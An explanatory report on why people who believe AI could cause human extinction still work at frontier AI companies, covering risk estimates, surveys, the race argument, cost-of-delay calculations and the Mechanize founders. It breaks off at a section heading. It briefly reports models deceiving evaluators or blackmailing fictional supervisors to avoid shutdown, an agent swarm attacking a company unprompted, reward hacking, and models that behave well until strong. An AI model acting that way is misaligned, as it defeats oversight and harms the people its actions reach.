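# How people who accept AI risk concerns come to work on frontier capability development

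## The people, the companies and the apparent contradiction

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models of their time. In the West, the term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their founders, leaders and researchers believe the technology could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. They still work at companies that bring that technology closer, which outsiders tend to find baffling.

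The apparent contradiction reached a very large audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Fortune (2026) reported that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text and acquires much of its raw ability. Two colleagues who had not resigned supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was above 10% and that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superhuman system aligned. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Novara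 Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) reports that in November at least 24 people at the two companies told Axios that researchers could not control the most advanced models.

Marketing is a poor explanation of where the fear of extinction came from, because several founders voiced it years before they had anything to sell, though companies may have made use of it since. Critics say that talk of extinction makes the products look powerful, lifts valuations and invites regulation that would suit the incumbents. If none of these people meant what they said, there would be no contradiction to explain, but Coxon's case does not fit that view well. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. His departure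 is not evidence of whether executives with large stakes are sincere.

### What the terms mean

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, rather than by writing its goals line by line, and a model can score well while having learned something slightly different from what they wanted. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but people concerned about AI risk fear that a system more capable than its makers could hide the difference and resist correction. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions simulations in which models reportedly tried to deceive evaluators, or to avoid a shutdown by blackmailing fictional supervisors.

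Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Misalignment is one way this could happen, and people using AI to make biological weapons is another. In this report, accepting the concern means believing both that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of causing such a catastrophe and that this should affect what one does. Some people believe the first without the second. Kaste, reporting for NPR, met a start-up founder in San Francisco who put the odds of doom at around 50% and smiled as he said so, because he thought nobody could do anything about it.

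That founder was giving his "p(doom)", half-joking slang for a person's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. These figures mostly aren't comparable, though they sound as if they are. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports Dario Amodei's and Elon Musk's, which are among the best known. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Geoffrey Irving's and, at second hand, Marcus Williams's. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports Neel Nanda's.

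| Person | Position | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic, alignment science | above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, chief executive | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving | formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction, with no date attached |
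| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | at least 10% | extinction |
| Elon Musk | xAI | up to 20% | extinction |

Williams's number assumes that governments and companies do nothing, so Williams's overall estimate could be much lower. Amodei's number includes outcomes short of extinction. Axios notes that people inside a company may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. None of these numbers is a measured frequency, but they do show that the speakers do not regard the danger as remote.

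Whether such a belief conflicts with a job depends a good deal on the job. Capability work mainly makes models more capable, and safety work is meant to make them reliable, controllable or less harmful. Coxon's pre-training research is plainly capability work, while Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which studies why models do what they do, does safety work. A single job can be both, because capability work is defined by its effect and safety work by its intention.

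Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is the clearest example. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train systems towards goals that nobody can write down precisely. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the main system is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The researchers tried it on simulated robots and video games and thought of it as safety research. OpenAI later used the same method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, mainly to make models better at solving them.

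Evaluations can also serve both safety and capability development. A company can learn from a test for dangerous abilities that it needs safeguards, and its engineers can use the same test to find what the model still cannot do. Staff who design a model's character choose its values and manner and train it to have them, which may make it more honest and will probably also make more people want to use it. Someone in one of these jobs can sincerely consider it safety work even if a critic just as sincerely considers it capability work.

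### Three companies whose founders cited the danger

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A year later Legg told an interviewer on the web forum LessWrong that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain in 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Altman had written on his blog that February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk had compared AI research to summoning a demon. They started OpenAI partly so that Google would not have the field to itself. This was an early form of the race argument, that careful people should be among the first to build dangerous AI because others will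 build it anyway. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for ever larger models. Musk, who had left its board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. Each new company began partly as a response to the danger of AI, or to the people already handling that danger, and each eventually became another competitor at the frontier.

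In May 2023 leaders of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists Altman, the board member Adam D'Angelo and the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba among the signatories from OpenAI. Both Amodeis signed for Anthropic, and an earlier edition also lists their co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. By 2025 Altman sounded more optimistic and was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In September 2026 he was among the OpenAI leaders who warned, in Axios's summary, that AI was speeding into a scary and uncontrollable phase.

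### How common the concern is

Founders and people who resign publicly are a poor guide to everyone else. Surveys should help, but the two that people might most naturally compare seem to contradict each other.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning. According to the abstract, 78% of them agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though the results table gives 77%. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a much larger survey from University College London, in which researchers in more than 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Of 3,718 responses, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, at 9.9%.

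Much of the gap comes from how the questions were asked. Field's respondents were shown a statement about what researchers ought to care about, and they could agree with it and with other statements too. 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Karanam's respondents had to come up with a worry unprompted, and naming one left less room for others. Her categories also contribute to the gap, because a further 4.0% named alignment and control and 1.0% named human disempowerment, both of which many safety researchers would count as part of the same fear. But even if no answer fell under two headings, the three categories add up to only about 8%.

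Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-twenty chance could easily tick "agree" for Field and write "misinformation" for Karanam. Many researchers seem to be in roughly that position. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 responses. A later round, from December 2024, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. In both rounds the mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

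Neither Field nor Karanam tried to sample the staff of frontier AI companies. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published academic papers, and about a tenth replied. Only 18 of those who replied worked in industry, and he does not name their employers. Karanam found that equal shares of industry and academic respondents named existential risk, but "industry" includes many firms that train no frontier models. Both samples may well include a few frontier employees, though nobody can identify them.

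The closest thing to direct evidence of frontier staff's views on AI risk is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at frontier companies and four more had done so before. Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. These results fit Marks's remark about worried insiders, but the sample supports only weak conclusions. The team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal recommendations or contacts made in a training programme for alignment researchers. The share of frontier staff who accept the concern remains unknown.

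### Whose cases are on record

Much of the documentation comes from Anthropic, where employees such as Hubinger and Marks discuss the danger in public under their own names. Zvi, who criticizes all the companies, finds in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Anthropic's technical staff have a greater sense of understanding and responsibility than staff elsewhere, though still not enough. Anthropic's staff have left a long record of considered arguments because they write a lot. That record does not show that they reason more than others do, or that people who stay silent at other companies do not worry.

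Fewer examples come from OpenAI, but some are very senior people. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the same week Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and said he expected humanity to lose control permanently of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over its safety culture, but he doesn't belong in this group, since Zvi describes him as not especially worried about existential risk.

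The most fully documented case at Google DeepMind is Nanda, who told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he could not imagine wanting a career away from the forefront of AI, "helping it go better". According to SMARTmania, he has also said that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. He said this in a series of filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former staff of three companies. Palisade says the series over-represents members of safety teams, and most of the public record has the same bias. The contradiction is sharpest for people who accept the concern and do capability work, but they rarely explain themselves while still in the job.

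The evidence from xAI comes almost entirely from Musk. Meta's best-known commentator on AI risk was its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, a sceptic who considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and centralised control of AI the greater danger. Apart from an open letter that employees of several companies signed in 2026, there is little other evidence from either firm.

### The candidate explanations

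The writer Jasmine Sun has been interviewing frontier researchers off the record. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes two of the motives she identified: a conviction that the benefits of success would justify the harm along the way, and a belief that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, so the frontier is the best place to shape it. These are the reasons people give, and even a sincere reason may not be what actually moved them. At least five explanations are possible, and several could be true of the same person.

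Concerned people may have concluded that a catastrophe is less likely if they work at the frontier than if they stay away. They may have already wanted the job for its pay, prestige or intellectual interest, and judged the arguments for taking it too favorably without noticing. They may have taken it for ordinary reasons and found a strategic justification later, when they needed one. Their beliefs and commitments may have shifted gradually among like-minded colleagues, until they accepted work they would have refused on their first day. Or perhaps few people changed their minds much, and the companies simply employ the concerned people who can live with the work, because the rest never apply or soon leave.

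## What accepting the risk commits a person to

Believing that AI might kill everyone does not by itself rule out any job. A researcher who puts the chance at 10% acts against her own judgment by building AI only if she also believes that her work adds to the danger and that nothing she expects from the work justifies the added risk. If she sincerely rejects either belief, she is being consistent, though she may still be badly wrong. Pointing at her job isn't enough to show that she is wrong, so her critics have to show a mistake in her views about AI or ethics.

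### Estimating, acting and professing

When people say that someone "believes in the risk", they sometimes mean only that she has given a number on a survey, which is weak evidence of anything more. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that most machine-learning researchers have no state of mind that corresponds to a probability of AI catastrophe. They give a figure when asked, but they probably reason in a more conservative way that filters such possibilities out. That would explain how the median respondent in a large survey can answer 5% or 10% and apparently not change what they do. The explanation is less plausible for someone like Hubinger, who works on the problem full time.

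A belief guides action if the person would have chosen differently without it. Someone who accepts the risk might resign, but she might also ask to move from pre-training to a safety team, refuse a project, or write down in advance what would make her leave. Two people with the same estimate of the risk can also act on it in opposite ways, one by joining Anthropic and the other by picketing it, so one cannot tell from a job title whether the belief had any influence.

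A person can also profess a belief that doesn't affect what they expect or do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used "belief in belief" for the view that believing in God is good, which a person can hold without believing in God. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, later applied the phrase to people who profess a claim but don't expect its consequences. A researcher whose colleagues trade p(doom) figures over lunch could easily start giving one too, without it changing what they expect.

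A risk estimate that doesn't guide a person's behavior is hard to detect from outside, because fatalism looks much the same. A fatalist like the start-up founder NPR interviewed has no reason to behave differently, whatever the odds. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), includes a cynic's version, in which engineers assume that somebody else will build the thing if they don't, and that they might as well get rich before they die. Yudkowsky and Soares think such explanations often oversimplify human psychology, but that this one may contain a little truth. It may be more useful to ask what a person would do differently if her estimate doubled. If she would do nothing differently, and she is not a fatalist, the estimate probably isn't guiding her.

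### Seven reasons for carrying on

After the extinction statement of May 2023, some outsiders were so puzzled by the signatories that they proposed near-conspiracy theories about their motives. In response, Daniel Eth, a researcher who writes about AI, listed for lay readers seven reasons why someone who fears extinction might continue to work on AI. He said he was neither defending nor criticising these researchers. People who give these reasons deny different parts of the contradiction between fearing AI and working on it, and each reason commits them to something different.

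Some researchers think that their own work isn't dangerous. One reason Eth gives is that a person's specific research carries no real risk. This is easy to accept from someone who trains a model to read X-rays, but much harder to accept from someone who does pre-training at a frontier company. Another is that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can), is far enough away for research to be safe for now. That reason stops holding as AGI gets closer, so a researcher who relied on it in 2023 should be able to say how close AGI would have to come before she stopped. The people Coxon described can't use it at all, because they expect that AI could wipe out humanity before 2030.

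Others think that their work reduces the danger. They may believe that AGI is inevitable and will go better if they are involved, which is the race argument applied to an individual. Or they may believe that advanced AI would protect humanity from other catastrophes. Goedecke, a software engineer who has written about why people with these fears work in AI, summarizes this hope as the idea that an AI powerful enough to end humanity is powerful enough to save it. The strength of this argument depends on how large the other dangers are. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that engineered pandemics had about a one in thirty chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and unaligned AI about one in ten. If the pandemic risk is spread evenly, it is about a third of a percentage point per decade. AI that arrived ten years early and immediately ended that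 risk would therefore reduce the total danger only if it added less than that amount itself, which is a demanding condition for anyone who shares Ord's view of AI.

People who give the remaining reasons accept that the danger is real. Some researchers are committed to science for its own sake. This position is coherent, but they still have to explain why strangers should bear a risk of death to satisfy someone else's curiosity. Others believe the benefits of AGI would outweigh even a risk of extinction. A few believe AGI would be worth having even if it did cause human extinction, for instance because the AIs that replaced us would matter as much as we do. This last group can assign a high probability to extinction without accepting the concern in the sense used here, since they don't regard the outcome as a catastrophe.

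### What researchers told Jasmine Sun

Unlike Eth, who listed reasons a researcher could have, Jasmine Sun asked researchers for their own. For what she calls a little personal project, she sat down with friends, acquaintances and strangers at frontier companies for about an hour at a time and asked how they thought AI would affect the world. She described the results in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded on 4 June 2026.

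Sun asked people building AI what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea and didn't expect many jobs to be left. She then asked why they were building the technology and whether that felt dissonant. The more common answer, she told 80,000 Hours, was that success would be worth the harm on the way because it would bring an end to disease, perhaps an end to death, very cheap goods, and a life of leisure on a universal basic income.

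Sun calls the belief that somebody will build superintelligence regardless "techno-determinism". In her account, a worried employee who stays to make a safer product moves easily to the less lofty thought that one might as well secure a stake in the future. Many young people in the industry fear a "permanent underclass" of those who own no part of frontier AI when it replaces their labour. A friend of Sun's doing a doctorate at Berkeley said that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early for jobs at AI companies.

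Unlike many survey respondents, those students are acting on a belief about AI, but it is the belief that AI will soon do most paid work. Equity is useful only if its owner is alive, so wanting a stake is compatible with a 10% p(doom) but isn't motivated by it. A person can take AI seriously enough to leave a doctorate without her estimate of extinction risk affecting what she does.

The rarest attitude Sun encountered, which she calls "successionist-lite", was indifference to whether humans stay in control, or even a preference that they should not. One man at a conference workshop told her that everyone was worrying about humans after AGI, while he worried that "the monkeys" would still be in charge. Another said on a walk that he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun heard these remarks in casual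 conversation and describes the speakers as influential people in the AI community. They may not work at frontier companies, and she does not think the view is common there.

People probably speak more freely off the record, which makes Sun's account valuable, but nobody can check the quotations or find out which company a speaker works for. The account includes no interview count or proportions. Sun's *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026) mentions more than 50 interviews for her *New York Times* essay on the underclass, but those included economists and policy experts, so the number is little guide to how many frontier researchers she met. Some of the people she spoke to came from her own social circle in San Francisco. She warns that much of the talk is hyperbole, and that the permanent underclass is partly "an edgy joke".

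Her interviews are also hard to interpret because they covered mass unemployment as well as extinction. A researcher who says that the benefits will justify the harm may be thinking of ten bad years in the labour market, which is very different from accepting a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Her subjects also gave their reasons after they had taken the job, in answer to a question that more or less invited them to defend it. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of what moved these researchers, though they are good evidence of which reasons circulate among them.

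### Counting the cost of delay

The answer that the benefits justify the danger is the easiest to quantify. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make existential risk from AI a respectable subject, has recently offered a version of it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary mortality. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* puts the toll at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year.

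A simplified example shows how the argument works. Suppose that 60 million people die each year, that 8.1 billion are alive now, and that nobody else counts. A ten-year delay then costs at most 600 million lives, or 7.4% of everyone alive. It costs that many only if AI would have prevented every one of those deaths from the day it arrived. Against this, the delay gives researchers time to make AI safer. If it lowers the probability of extinction by Δp, it saves Δp × 8.1 billion lives on average, so it is worth having when

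Δp × 8.1 billion > 600 million, or Δp > 7.4 percentage points.

Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% would justify the wait, but cutting it from 10% to 5% would not. The size of the original risk matters only because it limits how large the reduction can be. By this reasoning, someone with a p(doom) of 50% who thinks another decade of research would not lower it should not wait at all.

The threshold of 7.4 points rests on assumptions that favor speed. If AI would have prevented only half of the deaths, the threshold falls to 3.7 points. It also falls slightly because the people who die during the wait would otherwise have faced the risk that remained at the end of it. If that remaining risk is 10%, this correction alone lowers the threshold to about 6.7 points.

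The case for speed looks far stronger if the alternative is never to build superintelligence at all. Suppose that the average person has 40 years left and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, so building it gives more expected years of life even if there is a 97% chance that everyone dies. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead* that some of the cases in Bostrom's paper favour an immediate launch at a 95% chance of doom. Most people would surely refuse such a gamble on humanity's behalf, which suggests that adding up expected years of life leaves out something they care about. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the milder conclusion that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also implies, worryingly, that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing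 to accept larger risks.

Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the welfare of the enormous number of people who might live in the future matters a great deal now. Bostrom acknowledges this limit in his preface to the forum version of the paper. He writes that he had planned to analyse the question from an impersonal perspective too but left that out to save space, and that anyone who wants the best timeline all things considered must take other factors into account.

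Counting future people makes the condition far easier to meet. If humanity's survival means that F more people will live, and each counts as much as a person alive now, the condition becomes Δp > 600 million ÷ (8.1 billion + F).

| Who counts | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| The 8.1 billion people alive now | 7.4 points |
| Also 100 billion future people | 0.56 points |
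| Also 10 trillion future people | 0.006 points |

Someone who expects 10 trillion future people but gives each a hundredth of the weight of a living person gets the middle figure, and would still wait ten years to cut the risk by a little over half a percentage point. If the number of future people is very large, almost any delay that lowers the risk is worthwhile. But a delay that raised the risk by a hundredth of a point would then be worse than none, so a longtermist has to be fairly confident that waiting helps. The argument also assumes that nothing of comparable value would follow human extinction. A person who thinks a civilisation of AIs would be about as good as a human one can care about the distant future and still get a figure close to the one in the top row.

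Two researchers could agree on every fact about AI and reasonably disagree about a ten-year delay because only one gives weight to people who do not exist yet. But the calculation cannot settle whether either should take a job at a frontier company, since no individual's career decision moves the arrival of AI by ten years.

### The founders of Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, three researchers from Epoch AI, announced a company called Mechanize. Epoch is a non-profit that studies trends in AI, and Besiroglu had co-founded it in 2022. Mechanize aimed to supply, as soon as possible, what AI developers need for "the full automation of the economy". At launch, it estimated its potential market at around $60 trillion a year, the total wages of the world's workers.

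Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning, in which a model performs tasks such as debugging an application or adding a feature to a program, and receives a grade that serves as its reward. The company does not train models itself, but it supplies capability work by selling these environments to the leading AI developers. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) names Anthropic as a reported customer.

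The founders have since moved closer to the frontier. In August, Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) says Google planned to hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively. Google had completed the deal by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind from August.

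The launch drew furious criticism. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor". Another X user thought the announcement nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding frontier capability work all along. Zvi collects more measured criticism in *You Better Mechanize*. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee, found it jarring that people who built evaluations as a public good should use that work to speed up AI. Adam Scholl called full automation one of the most harmful aims anyone could pursue, and asked the founders whether they were simply not worried about existential risk.

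Scholl's complaint is about consequences and would apply equally to a founder who had never heard of AI safety. Elmore's is about loyalty and holds only if the founders once belonged to the side they are accused of betraying. Another charge was that they had accepted funding from people worried about AI and then used the results for the opposite purpose.

Besiroglu denied that the founders had been part of the AI safety community. Ngo noted the denial but maintained that they had benefited enough from the community for his criticism to stand. Barnett answered the charge about money by saying that he had never taken funds earmarked for slowing AI down, that Mechanize was a separate company with separate investors, and that it did not plan to make meaningful use of data or tools from his previous jobs. He also rejected the idea that a philanthropic grant to a former employer could bind him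 to the donors' opinions for life. His critics replied that "meaningful" could be interpreted in many ways, and that a duty could last a few years even if it was not lifelong.

When the founders discuss risk, they mostly argue against the extinction thesis. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which shaped humans to have children but produced humans who use contraception. The founders answer that training gives developers much finer control over what a network learns, because it adjusts every parameter directly, whereas evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its lifetime. They also expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist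 control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world, and developers can find and correct faults. They do call sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by gaming the measure) "certainly concerning".

This argues against near-certain doom, but it is much less effective against someone who thinks the chance is 10%, because that person can accept that iteration may work nine times out of ten. The essay doesn't give its own probability. The founders ask for evidence from existing systems, and commenters replied that some dangers, such as a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave, might produce little evidence in weaker systems.

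Their views on value matter at least as much. Before Mechanize existed, Barnett argued that the usual case for delaying AI rests on a preference for the human species rather than on impartial concern for welfare. Extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, he wrote, but AIs could build a civilisation with great moral value. For people alive today, he thought acceleration was the pragmatic choice if the risk was below about 15%. His reasoning is close to the calculation above, but it uses the total risk where it should use the reduction in risk from a delay. At a total risk of 15%, a ten-year delay would be worth it for living people if it removed about half of the risk.

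In a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel at the time of the launch, Besiroglu and Erdil predicted that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive between 2040 and 2045. They expected AIs to end up with most of the world's resources through ordinary economic growth, and saw little reason for them to take the rest by force. They were unsure whether speeding AI up made a good outcome more or less likely, but thought people alive today deserved more weight than future people, whom one can hardly predict or influence. Zvi's summary is hostile, and he considers many of these beliefs badly mistaken, but he concludes that anyone who held them would have had ample reason to start the company.

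The founders are confident partly because they think AGI is decades away, yet their company aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible. If they succeed much sooner than they expected, they will have less of the time their confidence depends on. This is a tension rather than a contradiction, because they could reply that they expect to correct problems along the way in any case.

Whether Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu abandoned the concern depends on what they believed before 2025, and there is little evidence about that. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three over several years, said that they discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to acceleration or especially committed to safety, and that he did not feel betrayed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed and pointed to a statement that AI risks were worth taking seriously, but it came from Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's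 director, who did not join Mechanize. None of the critics Zvi quotes cites a passage where any of the three says that the danger of extinction is a reason to slow AI down.

They most likely never held the concern in the form their critics assumed. They studied the same questions as people who feared extinction, in an organisation that some of those people supported, so outsiders probably assumed they had reached the same conclusions. But they may have changed their views gradually in private. Neither Lin's impression nor Besiroglu's denial rules that out, and Besiroglu had an obvious interest in denying it.

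The complaint about trust holds whether or not Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett ever changed their minds. People who fear AI had supported Epoch because they wanted good forecasts, and a good forecasting group needs staff who disagree with its funders. If those staff may later use what they learned to speed up AI, funders have a reason to hire only people who already agree with them, and colleagues have a reason to tell such staff less.

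## The argument that careful developers should build it first

Unlike the founders of Mechanize, who mostly argue that the danger is smaller than other people think, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic took the danger seriously and built the technology partly for that reason. Their reasoning has influenced many more people than the few who start companies. Mikhail Samin, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, claims on LessWrong (*Mikhail Samin's Shortform*) that dozens of people do capability work at Anthropic because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and that they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He gives no source for the number and thinks these people are wrong.

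In its strongest form, the race argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build extremely powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. The chance of catastrophe depends on how careful the builder is.
3. Careful people have much more influence at the frontier than they would have elsewhere.
4. Their presence removes more risk than it adds by making the race faster.

If all four are true, careful people reduce the danger by starting a frontier company or keeping one going. That conclusion is about companies, and how much one employee adds also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. Many people who accept that AI is coming and that it matters how careful its developers are still reject the conclusion, usually because they think another competitor makes things worse.

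### From Google to China

Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk an early version of the argument on 25 May 2015. Tech Emails lists the email among the documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the text. Altman thought the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". According to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he imagined that a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world while the staff received start-up-like pay.

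Altman went straight from AI's inevitability to his conclusion, without explaining why his project would be more careful than Google or how a second project would affect the pace of the first. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that he later wrote, on 24 June, that the project should aim to build general AI before anyone else did. He said its purpose should be "individual empowerment", a distributed future that seemed to him the safest. In November, according to an archive that OpenAI published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. In these emails, at least, being careful mostly means keeping AI out of one company's hands and thinking hard before a release, neither of which would help much against an AI that its own developers could not control.

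Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, to give it a lead over other developers. He and his colleagues later made a related case for their own company, Anthropic. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it existed largely because safety research needed frontier models, and that it generally didn't publish its capability research because it didn't want to speed up progress. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic describes its position as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

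In November 2026, Amodei gave a fuller account of the bet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He had decided that the risk depended on how people built AI, so a careful company could lower the risk from everyone's models as well as its own. Other companies would adopt the safety techniques it published, and they would copy its responsible practices once they saw that those practices attracted talent. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", and he denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He admits that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

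Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had asked the whole field to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

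Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also urged companies to set standards together voluntarily while laws were pending, and argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

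Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Donald Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had by then already submitted a confidential draft filing for a possible share offering. A leading company also loses much less from a slowdown that binds everyone than from one it undertakes alone. Amodei himself presents a slowdown that binds everyone as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

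This is consistent with the race argument, because a company that believes others will carry on regardless has little reason to stop alone and good reason to ask them to slow down with it. But in making his appeal, Amodei concedes that the pace is partly a matter of choice and that the present pace is dangerous. The competitor who supposedly makes holding back pointless has also changed. For Altman in 2015 it was Google. Anthropic's founders had just left OpenAI when they started the company, and Amodei now warns mostly about authoritarian states.

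### Whether somebody will build it anyway

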